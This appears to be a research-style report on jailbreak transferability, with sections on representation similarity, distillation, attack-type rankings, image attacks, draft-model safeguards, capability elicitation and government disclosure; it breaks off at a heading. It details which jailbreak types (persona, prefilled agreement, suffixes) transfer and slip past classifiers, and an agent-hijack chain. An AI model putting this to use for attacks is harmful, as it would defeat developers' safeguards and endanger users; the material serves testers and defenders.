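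Testers can still include suffixes among their attacks on a new model if they build many of them using several source models. With grey-box access, they should also record which layer of safeguards blocked each suffix that failed, as they would in a retest.

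## Judging whether an attack will work on another developer's model

In the suffix experiments, the same attack worked on one developer's model and failed on another's, and the models' names and sizes were little help in predicting the result. A tester who finds a serious jailbreak has to decide which other companies to warn and which models to test first, so even a rough forecast is useful.

Angell, Brinkmann and He studied 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the published version of their study, identifies two predictors of transfer: how strong the attack is on the source model and how similarly the two models represent ordinary text.

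### Measuring how similar two models are

As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, which are its internal representation of the prompt. Nobody can compare these lists number by number if their lengths differ, and Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers where Gemma 7B uses 3,072. Angell and colleagues instead compare which prompts each model treats as alike:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts.
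2. Record each model's numbers at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers.
3. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts with the closest numbers in that model. These are its neighbours.
4. Compare the neighbours across the two models:

similarity = neighbour links that both models have ÷ neighbour links that at least one model has

Two models with identical neighbours score 1. Models with unrelated neighbours would share about one in 100 by chance and score about 0.005. Scores above 0.5, which require sharing at least 67 of 100 neighbours, were rare.

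Because the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't simply reflect whether two models refuse the same things. This is also a weakness, as an audience member pointed out when Angell (2026) gave a talk on the study, because a model would look almost the same before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation is more convincing. This defends the theory well, but a tester predicting whether an attack will transfer between two particular models still needs to know about their safety training.

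An outsider can't calculate the score for a commercial model whose internal activity is secret. Two developers could calculate it together without exchanging their models, because they would only need to share the lists of neighbours.

### How well the predictors work

The 20 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score over ten answers. It counted as a success on the target model if at least one of ten answers scored 0.5 or more. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

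An attack's strength on the source model predicted transfer well for every pair of very similar models. It also did so for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity doesn't mean an attack won't transfer. Angell described the overall correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were versions of Llama 70B.

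The measure shows how predictable transfer is, not how common it is. Suppose the only prompts that worked on a target were the 50 of the 10,329 that were strongest on the source. Strength on the source would then predict transfer perfectly, even though fewer than one prompt in 200 worked. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to try the strongest attacks first, but it does not show how many of them will succeed.

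### What happened when one model learned from another

Similar models often share a developer, training data and safety training, and any of these could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They used three pairs from different families:

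- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because training on harmless answers alone would have badly damaged its safeguards. The teacher never answered a harmful request or a jailbreak.

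Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. For the largest pair, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours in 100. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher.

The average rose after distillation because it includes only prompts that are strong on the student, and distillation changed which prompts those were. No prompt became more effective against the teacher, since the teacher and the collection of prompts stayed the same. One persona attack, which tells the model to play an amoral character, scored almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B before distillation, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly resisted it. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse it too, so Qwen became a better guide to what works on Llama partly because it had become safer.

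The researchers also built new suffixes against each student, before and after distillation. Those built after distillation worked better on the teachers in every case, so distilling first would help an attacker. In the talk, Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair, roughly 50% for the next and more for the largest.

These experiments support the idea that similarity causes transfer, but they don't isolate similarity as the cause. Distillation also changes a student's style and habits, and the experiments didn't include a comparison student that learned from an unrelated model. When an audience member asked whether any extra training might have produced the same gain in safety, Angell said the evidence couldn't settle the question. The published abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* says that distillation "systematically" increases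 transfer, while another version says "causally". "Systematically" fits the evidence better, since it comes from three pairs of models and one training recipe.

### Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. If the accusation is right, the Chinese companies' open-weight models could be unusually useful for developing attacks on the American models, and account monitoring would not detect that work.

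This is an inference from Angell's result on much smaller models. Some older evidence supports it, since suffixes built on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked especially well on GPT-3.5. But it is unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Reuters reported that one US official considered it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each company also adds its own safety training, and the American products have classifiers that distillation doesn't copy.

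A direct test would need three models: the suspected student, its suspected teacher, and another American model that had similar safeguards but that the student had not learned from. If attacks developed on the student worked much better on the suspected teacher than on the other model, distillation would be a likely reason. If they worked equally well on both, they would probably be exploiting something more general.

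### Why persona attacks transferred better than ciphers

Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks, which are written in ordinary language, transferred far more often than attacks that disguise the request in a cipher. They suggest this is because attacks in ordinary language use representations that models share, while cipher attacks depend on the quirks of one model.

Weaker models often can't decode a cipher, which is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. In Angell's example, a model received a request with all its vowels removed and replied with harmless general information. Such an attack fails because the target isn't capable enough, so it may work on a more capable model from the same developer.

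Persona attacks also tend to succeed more often, which makes them more likely to work on both of any two models. Angell said in the talk that different kinds of attack might work through different mechanisms, although all of them could be connected to how models represent text. In any case, it is worth testing persona attacks early on other companies' models, and cipher attacks early on the most capable of those models.

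### Which of 13 attacks transferred best

Xu and colleagues rank attacks by how well finished prompts work on other models. They built the prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three target models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The last column divides the average success rate on the targets by the average on the sources.

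| Type of attack | Sources | Targets | Targets ÷ sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's word probabilities | 74.3% | 43.4% | 0.58 |
| Persuasive rewording | 48.1% | 35.8% | 0.74 |
| Request hidden inside another task | 78.5% | 32.3% | 0.41 |
| Gradual steering over a conversation | 63.1% | 30.6% | 0.48 |
| Rewording by an AI with a library of strategies | 41.4% | 30.0% | 0.73 |
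| Rewording by an AI through trial and error | 39.0% | 28.4% | 0.73 |
| Reordered text | 43.9% | 22.9% | 0.52 |
| Translation into other languages | 30.0% | 19.2% | 0.64 |
| Request disguised as computer code | 52.9% | 18.0% | 0.34 |
| Request broken into pieces | 26.1% | 11.4% | 0.44 |
| Variations on ready-made templates | 50.0% | 7.8% | 0.16 |
| Many small random edits | 18.4% | 4.1% | 0.22 |
| Cipher | 29.3% | 3.7% | 0.13 |

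The three attacks that reword the request in ordinary language kept the largest share of their success, and the cipher kept the smallest. This fits Angell's finding, although the template attack, which also uses ordinary language, kept only about a sixth of its success.

The attack with the highest rate, 43.4%, gets the model to begin its answer by agreeing. Xu and colleagues think it transfers because all language models tend to continue text in the way it began. But all three targets were open-weight models, and two came from the same families as source models, so some of the 43.4% may be transfer between models from the same developer.

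That attack also did badly on several commercial models even when the researchers built it specifically for them. It succeeded 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen 2.5 Max. Hiding the request inside another task worked 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini. A tester choosing one attack to try on an unfamiliar commercial model would do better with this method, even though it ranked lower.

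Xu and colleagues also measured how evenly each method's success is spread when the attacker rebuilds the attack for every model. If αᵢ is the success rate on model i, the index is

concentration = Σᵢ (αᵢ ÷ Σⱼ αⱼ)²

With ten models, the score ranges from 0.1, when an attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, when it works on only one. The attack that disguises a request as code scored 0.11, with success rates from 28% to 80%. But its finished prompts succeeded on only 18% of attempts on the target models. A company that tested only those prompts would have underestimated its risk, because the method worked on every developer's model.

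### Why image attacks often fail to transfer

If a model accepts images, an attacker with a copy of it can adjust an image's pixels until the model answers a forbidden request. Such images rarely work on other models. A 2024 study tested more than 40 open models and found transferable image jailbreaks "extremely difficult to obtain", according to its abstract on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme.

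Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute this to where an attack enters the model. A text attack gives every model the same words. An image first passes through a projector, a component that converts it into numbers the language model can use, and each model's projector does this differently. Altering an image is therefore more like directly changing one model's internal activity, and the same change may have no meaningful effect on another model.

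They show the principle with two simple networks that always give the same output. The first represents an input x as a list of numbers φ(x) and calculates its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The second rotates all the representations and adjusts its weights to compensate. A change to the input affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation, the effects are

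effect on the first network = w · δ

effect on the second network = w · (Qδ)

where Q is the rotation that relates the two. If δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network and Q is random, the effect on the second is zero on average and half the time goes in the wrong direction. Its typical size, as a share of the original effect, is about √(2 ÷ πH), where H is the length of the list. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%.

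Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They built text suffixes using pairs of models from a set of 16 that accept images, then tried each suffix on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that suffixes transferred better to models built on the same language model. Image attacks on models of this kind had transferred little or not at all, even when researchers built them using eight models at once. When Gupta and colleagues altered the projector's output directly instead of the image, the attacks transferred.

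A similar experiment used "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into a language model in place of words. These mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they often transferred at full strength among 13 versions of one small Llama model, whose internal numbers had stayed closely aligned through further training.

This theory is compatible with Angell's because the two studies measure similarity differently. A rotation leaves all the distances between prompts unchanged, so Gupta's two networks would have identical neighbours and score 1 on Angell's measure. Shared neighbours are the better guide for text attacks, which can transfer between models with very different internal numbers. Attacks on internal numbers also require those numbers to be aligned between the models.

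The findings on images apply to models built by attaching a separate image component to a language model. A model trained on images and text together from the start may behave differently. An image that contains readable words may transfer better than one with altered pixels, since different models can read the same words. A tester shouldn't treat the failure of one type of image attack as evidence about all of them.

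### Rival explanations

Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to shared representations. Another possibility is that companies train on much of the same public text, so their models learn the same exploitable patterns. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* reviews a similar proposal from earlier image research, that different models tend to learn the same fragile features. These explanations overlap, because similar data may make the representations similar.

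In Chang and colleagues' tests of small models, prompts that reliably worked on one model were only about two percentage points more likely to work reliably on another if both had learned from the same data. This is some evidence that sharing data doesn't make attacks much more likely to carry over, but all of these models had the same safety training, and different collections of text can still have a lot in common.

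Attacks could also transfer because developers teach refusal with similar examples and so leave similar gaps in their models' safety training. Lin and colleagues' suffix results for Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B Chat showed that safety training affects how vulnerable a model is, but they didn't show that it determines which attacks work on both of two vulnerable models.

Research on single models suggests that many attacks exploit a general weakness. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery derived a pattern of internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, quite different classes less effective. A shared mechanism would help explain why one model is vulnerable to many attacks. However, any of the three explanations could account for another model having the same weakness.

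Researchers could separate the explanations by taking two differently pretrained models and safety-training copies of each in two different ways, which makes four models. They would then develop attacks on one and try them on the other three. If the attacks worked mainly on the model with the same pretraining, shared representations or data would be the better explanation. If they worked mainly on the model with the same safety training, gaps in that training would be the better explanation. To separate data from representations, researchers could train models of different designs on the same text and check whether attacks still transfer more often between models with more similar representations.

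The comparison would have to account for how vulnerable each target is overall. Otherwise a poorly defended model would appear to share every attack, whatever the model's origins.

### From bare models to released products

Angell's study and Xu's ranking both cover models without the separate classifiers that protect many commercial products. Adding a classifier can reverse the ranking of attacks. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an open classifier, against attacks on two models. It blocked at least 99% of the successful probability-guided attacks, the type that had transferred best, but only 33% to 36% of the successful attacks that used persuasive rewording. If it blocked the same shares on the three target models, the probability-guided attack's success rate would fall from 43.4% to below 1%, while persuasive rewording's would fall from 35.8% to about 23%.

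Another defence, which reads the model's internal activity, stopped every persuasive rewording attack that had otherwise succeeded. For attacks in other languages, it stopped only 20% of those that had otherwise succeeded on one model and 49% on another. Two companies that use the same underlying model but different classifiers can therefore be vulnerable to different attacks, and comparing their models won't reveal this.

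Frontier models differ widely in how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, found many universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Counting the jailbreaks found in each model helps show which models have the weakest defences, but the counts measure transfer only if the testers also tried each model's jailbreaks on the others.

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on safeguards outside the model, because an attacker can use distillation to study weaknesses inside it. A company can also update a separate classifier quickly when another company reports an attack. But classifiers are AI models too, and if several companies build theirs from the same open model, an attack that gets past one might also get past the others.

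### Using transfer for defence

Developers can use transfer to detect jailbreaks. A classifier that reads only the request misses some jailbreaks that look innocent, while one that also reads the answer has to wait for a large model to write it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, instead use a small model to quickly write several draft answers, which an existing classifier reads together with the request. The large model runs only if the classifier finds nothing harmful.

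The method depends on jailbreaks for large models also working on small ones. To check this, Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and collected 4.23 million answers to them from six small models with between 125 million and one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, so a single draft was not a reliable warning. But the share of unsafe drafts differed enough between malicious and harmless requests to help tell them apart.

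The drafts reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks for two kinds of attack by an average of 32.4% compared with the same classifier reading only requests. Compared with the classifier reading the large model's answers, they reduced it by an average of 17.4% and cut the response time for jailbreak attempts on Llama 3 70B by 97%. Accuracy on harmless requests stayed at 98%, and those requests took 0.59% longer.

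The results varied widely between settings, with a standard deviation of 32.9 points for the first comparison and 44.7 for the second. Since the average reduction in the second was only 17.4%, the drafts almost certainly made detection worse sometimes.

Screening a small model's draft probably works less well against attacks that only a more capable model can follow. If the small model can't decode a cipher, it will write harmless nonsense, and the classifier may then let the request through to a large model that can. An attacker who knew about the drafts could also look for prompts that work on the large model but not the small one. Draft models are therefore more promising as an addition to classifiers that read the final answer than as a replacement for them.

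### A checklist for predicting transfer

The following questions, listed roughly in order of importance, can help a tester decide which models to try first. The answers only show whether an attack is more or less likely to work.

1. Does the target already answer the request when asked plainly? If so, a success there won't show transfer.
2. Has the attack worked on any other developer's model? One success elsewhere is better evidence than a theory about why it should transfer.
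3. How strong is it on the source? An attack that works in nine answers out of ten is a better candidate than one that worked once.
4. What kind of attack is it? Ordinary-language rewording tends to transfer better than ciphers, random edits or altered pixels.
5. Can the target follow it? If the attack needs decoding or complicated instructions, try the most capable models first.
6. How are the models related? A shared pretrained model or distillation makes transfer more likely, unless their safety training is very different.
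7. Which classifiers protect the target, and what do they read? An attack that leaves the harmful answer undisguised is less likely to get past a classifier that reads answers.

Testers should write down their estimated chance of success for each target before running the attack. After a few dozen forecasts, they can check whether the attacks they gave a 30% chance worked about 30% of the time.

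## Whether capability elicitation techniques carry over

The harm a jailbreak can do depends partly on how well the model performs the task once it complies. Testers therefore try to bring out a model's full ability before release. If they don't, customers and attackers may do it afterwards, with better tools and more time. As UK AISI points out, a pass rate alone doesn't show whether better engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

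Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) shows how a private tester elicits a model's capabilities. The security company tested the model without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in deployment. On FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real, current software and devices, it reported the success rate of whichever scaffold worked best. GPT-5.6 Sol still solved only 19 of the 197 challenges. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so a comparison between two models is fair only if testers try the same number of scaffolds on each.

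### Scaffolds moved to another model

Most of the evidence on transfer concerns scaffolds, which many researchers call "harnesses". A scaffold is a program, so researchers can run it unchanged with another model.

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write new agent designs, then tested them by having GPT-3.5 use them to solve visual puzzles. They then ran the three best designs on other models. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

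| Design | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured feedback and ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical committee | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Memory and refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| Best design made by people | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

The three designs were practically tied on GPT-3.5, where the margin of error was about 4 points, but on Claude Sonnet the third led by almost 9 points and the first did no better than a design made by people. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 was bad at judging its own answers and needed elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. A tester who saves only the top-scoring design may therefore discard the one that suits the next model best.

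In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own software, or scaffold. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its success rate on a set of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The final scaffold also raised OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%. The newer Claude model scored no higher than its predecessor with the original minimal scaffold, and outperformed it only with better tools, such as one for editing part of a file.

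Several 2026 studies, including *Agentic Harness Engineering*, *Harness^2*, *HarnessCompass* and *AutoSaddler*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They used different tasks, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Tuned on | Run on | Plain setup | Reused scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering* | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 |
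| *Harness^2* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | 58.5 | 75.8 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 35.6 |

Every reused scaffold in the table helped, even on another developer's model. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold found with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models by 3.8 to 23.3 points. But the gain can be tiny on a direct successor of the model used to find the scaffold. The scaffold from *Harness^2* raised GLM-5's coding score by 17.3 points but raised that of the successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, by only 0.3, although it raised Gemini's office work score by 6.4.

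These researchers were testing their own scaffolds, so the results may look better than a tester should expect. *AutoSaddler* also covers scaffolds from two rival methods, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by only 1.4 and 0.2 points. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) moved ten scaffolds tuned on one model to Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2, and the average gain was close to zero. On DeepSeek, eight of the ten did worse than the plain setup.

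One of the ten scaffolds raised Qwen's success rate from 13.9% to 21.0% because it included an editing tool. In the logs from the plain setup, Qwen wrote every software fix through the command line, where errors with quotation marks often stopped the fix from being saved. The editing tool avoided this problem. A scaffold seems to carry over best when the new model has the weakness it was built to correct, so testers should read some of the new model's failed runs before choosing one.

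### Prompts

Prompts carry over less predictably than tools, though *GEPA* (2025) reports a success. Prompts optimised on the small model Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six tests by 9 points. Three other methods that optimised prompts directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 3.3 to 6.1 points.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that moving optimised prompts between models helped in 31 of 49 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4 points on a reasoning test. A prompt optimised for one model can therefore make another look weaker than it is.

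*Agentic Harness Engineering* tests the parts of one scaffold separately, on the model the scaffold was built for. Adding only its stored lessons from earlier tasks raised the score by 5.6 points, adding only its tools raised it by 3.3, and adding only its system prompt lowered it by 2.3. Testers with little time should probably reuse the tools first and write new prompts.

### Repeated attempts

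A tester can give any model more attempts, so this method always carries over, but the gain varies. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five sets of tasks. Scores rose by 6.4 to 17.3 points when a task counted as solved if any submission was correct.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, extra submissions added 9.3 points when the model learned nothing about its earlier answers and 25.2 points when it learned whether each was right. An attacker writing a software exploit can often get such feedback by running the exploit. An untrained person asking about chemistry usually can't, so a score obtained with feedback may overstate what that person would achieve.

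The number of attempts can change which model looks stronger. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open model using an optimised scaffold with a model six times its size in a plain setup. On a legal task, the small model led by 16 points with one attempt. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model was 4 points behind. The scaffold had mostly made the small model more reliable on cases it could already solve, and extra attempts do the same.

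### Token budgets in UK AISI's cyber tests

An elicitation technique that did little for an old model can become important for its successors. One example is raising the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write while working on a task. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the result, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, reports that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

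UK AISI summarises cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) gives these estimates:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

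At either budget, frontier models can complete tasks three to three and a half times as long as the recent model can. But if one team tested the recent model with 50 million tokens and another tested a frontier model with 2.5 million, the weaker model would appear twice as good. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since UK AISI had earlier said that its longest task was 12 hours.

Tests with small token budgets miss a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. No model completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder.

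The token budget also affects how fast progress seems. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so UK AISI's trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

In UK AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

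Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.3 doublings, so it adds about 4.3 × b. Testers can't apply one standard correction to old scores, however, because b is larger for newer models. They need to test both models at the same budget. One long run is enough to obtain the scores for all smaller budgets if the log records when the model solved each task:

score at budget t = runs that had succeeded by t tokens ÷ all runs

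This works as long as the model doesn't know its budget, since a model that knew it had less might work differently.

The cyber results don't apply to every subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones and found that the larger budgets raised scores by an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on a set of 12 hard mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on health questions. A note published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is fine where a larger budget barely changes it, but that elsewhere the measure has to take the budget into account.

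Many attackers can afford large token budgets. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Testing costs more mainly because testers have to run many tasks several times each.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, such as successful solutions to similar tasks. The resulting changes fit one model's weights (its internal numbers), so a tester usually can't copy them to another developer's model or to a successor with new pretraining. The tester can reuse the examples and the training recipe, but has to run the training again and needs the developer's permission if the weights are secret.

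There is little public evidence on how much of the gain from fine-tuning carries over to another model. Transfer results for scaffolds and prompts are a poor substitute for that evidence, because fine-tuning can teach a model new material as well as help it use what it knows. Testers should treat a fine-tuning gain as a finding about one model until they have repeated the training on the next one.

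### When an old setup holds back a new model

An elicitation technique reused on another model can perform worse than no technique at all. One of the scaffolds that Wang and colleagues moved to DeepSeek V3.2 solved 24.7% of the software tasks, compared with 28.1% for the plain setup. After one round of tuning on DeepSeek, it solved 33.3%. The 3.4-point drop from the plain setup is small enough to be partly noise, but a tester who had only reused the scaffold would have underestimated the model's score by more than a quarter.

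Limits kept from the original setup can cause the same problem. The scaffold in *Agentic Harness Engineering* added 7.3 points to GPT-5.4 at the reasoning setting used for tuning, but only 2.3 when the same model was allowed to think longer. The time limit suited the original setting, but when the model thought longer, more attempts ran out of time and counted as failures.

Detailed instructions can also worsen the performance of a model that already works well without them. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes scaffolds that make a strong model fail on questions it would otherwise get right. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) makes a similar argument about prompts, and warns that a prompt that works well for GPT-4o may not work well for GPT-5.

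In a hypothetical example, a tester tunes a scaffold on an old model, reuses it on a new one, and later finds time to tune it again.

| Setup | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 45% |
| Scaffold tuned on the old model | 50% | 52% |
| Scaffold tuned again on the new model | not needed | 66% |

The scaffold added 20 points on the old model but only 7 on the new one. Retuning it for the new model raised the score by another 14 points, from 52 to 66. With the reused scaffold, the new model appeared to have improved by 2 points, when the improvement with equal effort was 16. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 60%, the score from the reused scaffold would not have triggered them. Comparing the reused scaffold with the plain setup would not have revealed the problem, because the scaffold still helped a little.

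To reduce this risk, testers can take the following steps with each new model:

1. Run the plain setup and the reused scaffold with the same budget and number of attempts.
2. Raise any limits on time, steps or tokens that were chosen for the old model.
3. Read failed runs to see whether the scaffold caused the failure.
4. Tune the scaffold on the new model, using different tasks from those that will produce the final score.
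5. Report the best result along with the plain one, the budget and the time spent on tuning.

Tuned scaffolds should still be compared with the plain setup, because eight of Wang and colleagues' ten scaffolds still performed worse than it after two rounds of tuning on DeepSeek V3.2. Tuning also has to fit into the test window. The ten rounds in *Agentic Harness Engineering* took about 32 hours, which fits in a five-day window, but a full run of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* took about two weeks.

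### Does elicitation know-how last longer than a jailbreak?

A developer can block a jailbreak, but blocking general methods, such as giving a model tools, more attempts or a larger budget, would make the product worse because customers use them for ordinary work. The developer can cap tokens on its own service or refuse to offer fine-tuning, but these limits don't apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. On this argument, knowing how to bring out a model's abilities stays useful to a tester for longer than a collection of jailbreaks does.

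The main objection is that new models soon make such know-how unnecessary. Scaffolds mostly help a model avoid mistakes, and a better model makes fewer of them. The tiny coding gain on Gemini 3.7 Flash is consistent with this. Developers can also train the gains into the model, as *Harness-Zero* (2026) proposes. A tester's scaffold might then add nothing to the next version.

This objection is convincing for particular prompts and scaffolds, but much less so for token budgets, which have become more useful with newer models. Its strength also depends on how hard the tasks are. A scaffold can add little when a model already solves nearly everything in a test, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than 90% of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, so better tools could still matter a great deal there.

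Whether know-how itself carries over is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues came close to measuring it by letting an AI system that improves scaffolds keep its own notes and diagnostic tools. The system did better than systems without that experience when it moved from software repair to a different set of computer tasks, but it had no clear advantage when it stayed with software repair and had to improve scaffolds for a new model. Human testers may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that experience with one model will make it easy to elicit capabilities from the next.

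## How government testers report what they find

A government tester who finds a working attack can tell the model's developer, colleagues elsewhere in government, other developers whose models may share the weakness, and the public. Reporting to the model's developer is the best documented of these. Telling other developers matters most when the attack also works on their models, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI has published a procedure for doing so.

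### Telling the developer

Both institutes work with companies under voluntary agreements. According to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the aim is to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

A report to a developer is usually one step in a longer exchange. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on the safeguards against biological misuse, and that the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. Anthropic had daily contact with its government testers during critical phases of their work.

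In July 2025, CAISI's experts found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a user's behalf. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but the experts then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

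The reports are private. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives no technical details and refers readers to the companies' posts. Most of what outsiders know about these findings therefore comes from the companies whose systems had the flaws. Their posts mostly describe weaknesses they had already dealt with, which is sensible for security but doesn't show how many others were still open.

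### Telling the rest of government

Experts from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute's founding document, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Some results probably have to stay secret even if the developer would agree to publish them, because confirming that a model's answer about a weapon is correct reveals what the government knows.

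Neither government has said publicly which agencies receive a working attack, which receive only a summary, or what an intelligence agency may do with a working attack.

Companies also report findings to the government. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to give officials the safeguards it builds in response so they can test them. Such reports can lead to restrictions on a model, as when the government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers.

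Government testers may not tell developers everything they find. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order has agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which lets them withhold some.

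### Telling the public

Governments have sometimes published full technical reports. The American and British institutes published one after jointly testing OpenAI's o1, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some were of unreleased models, so the public may not know those models exist.

UK AISI also publishes findings about many systems at once. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A general finding like this is much more useful to a legislator than to a hospital choosing between two products.

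CAISI has been more specific about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

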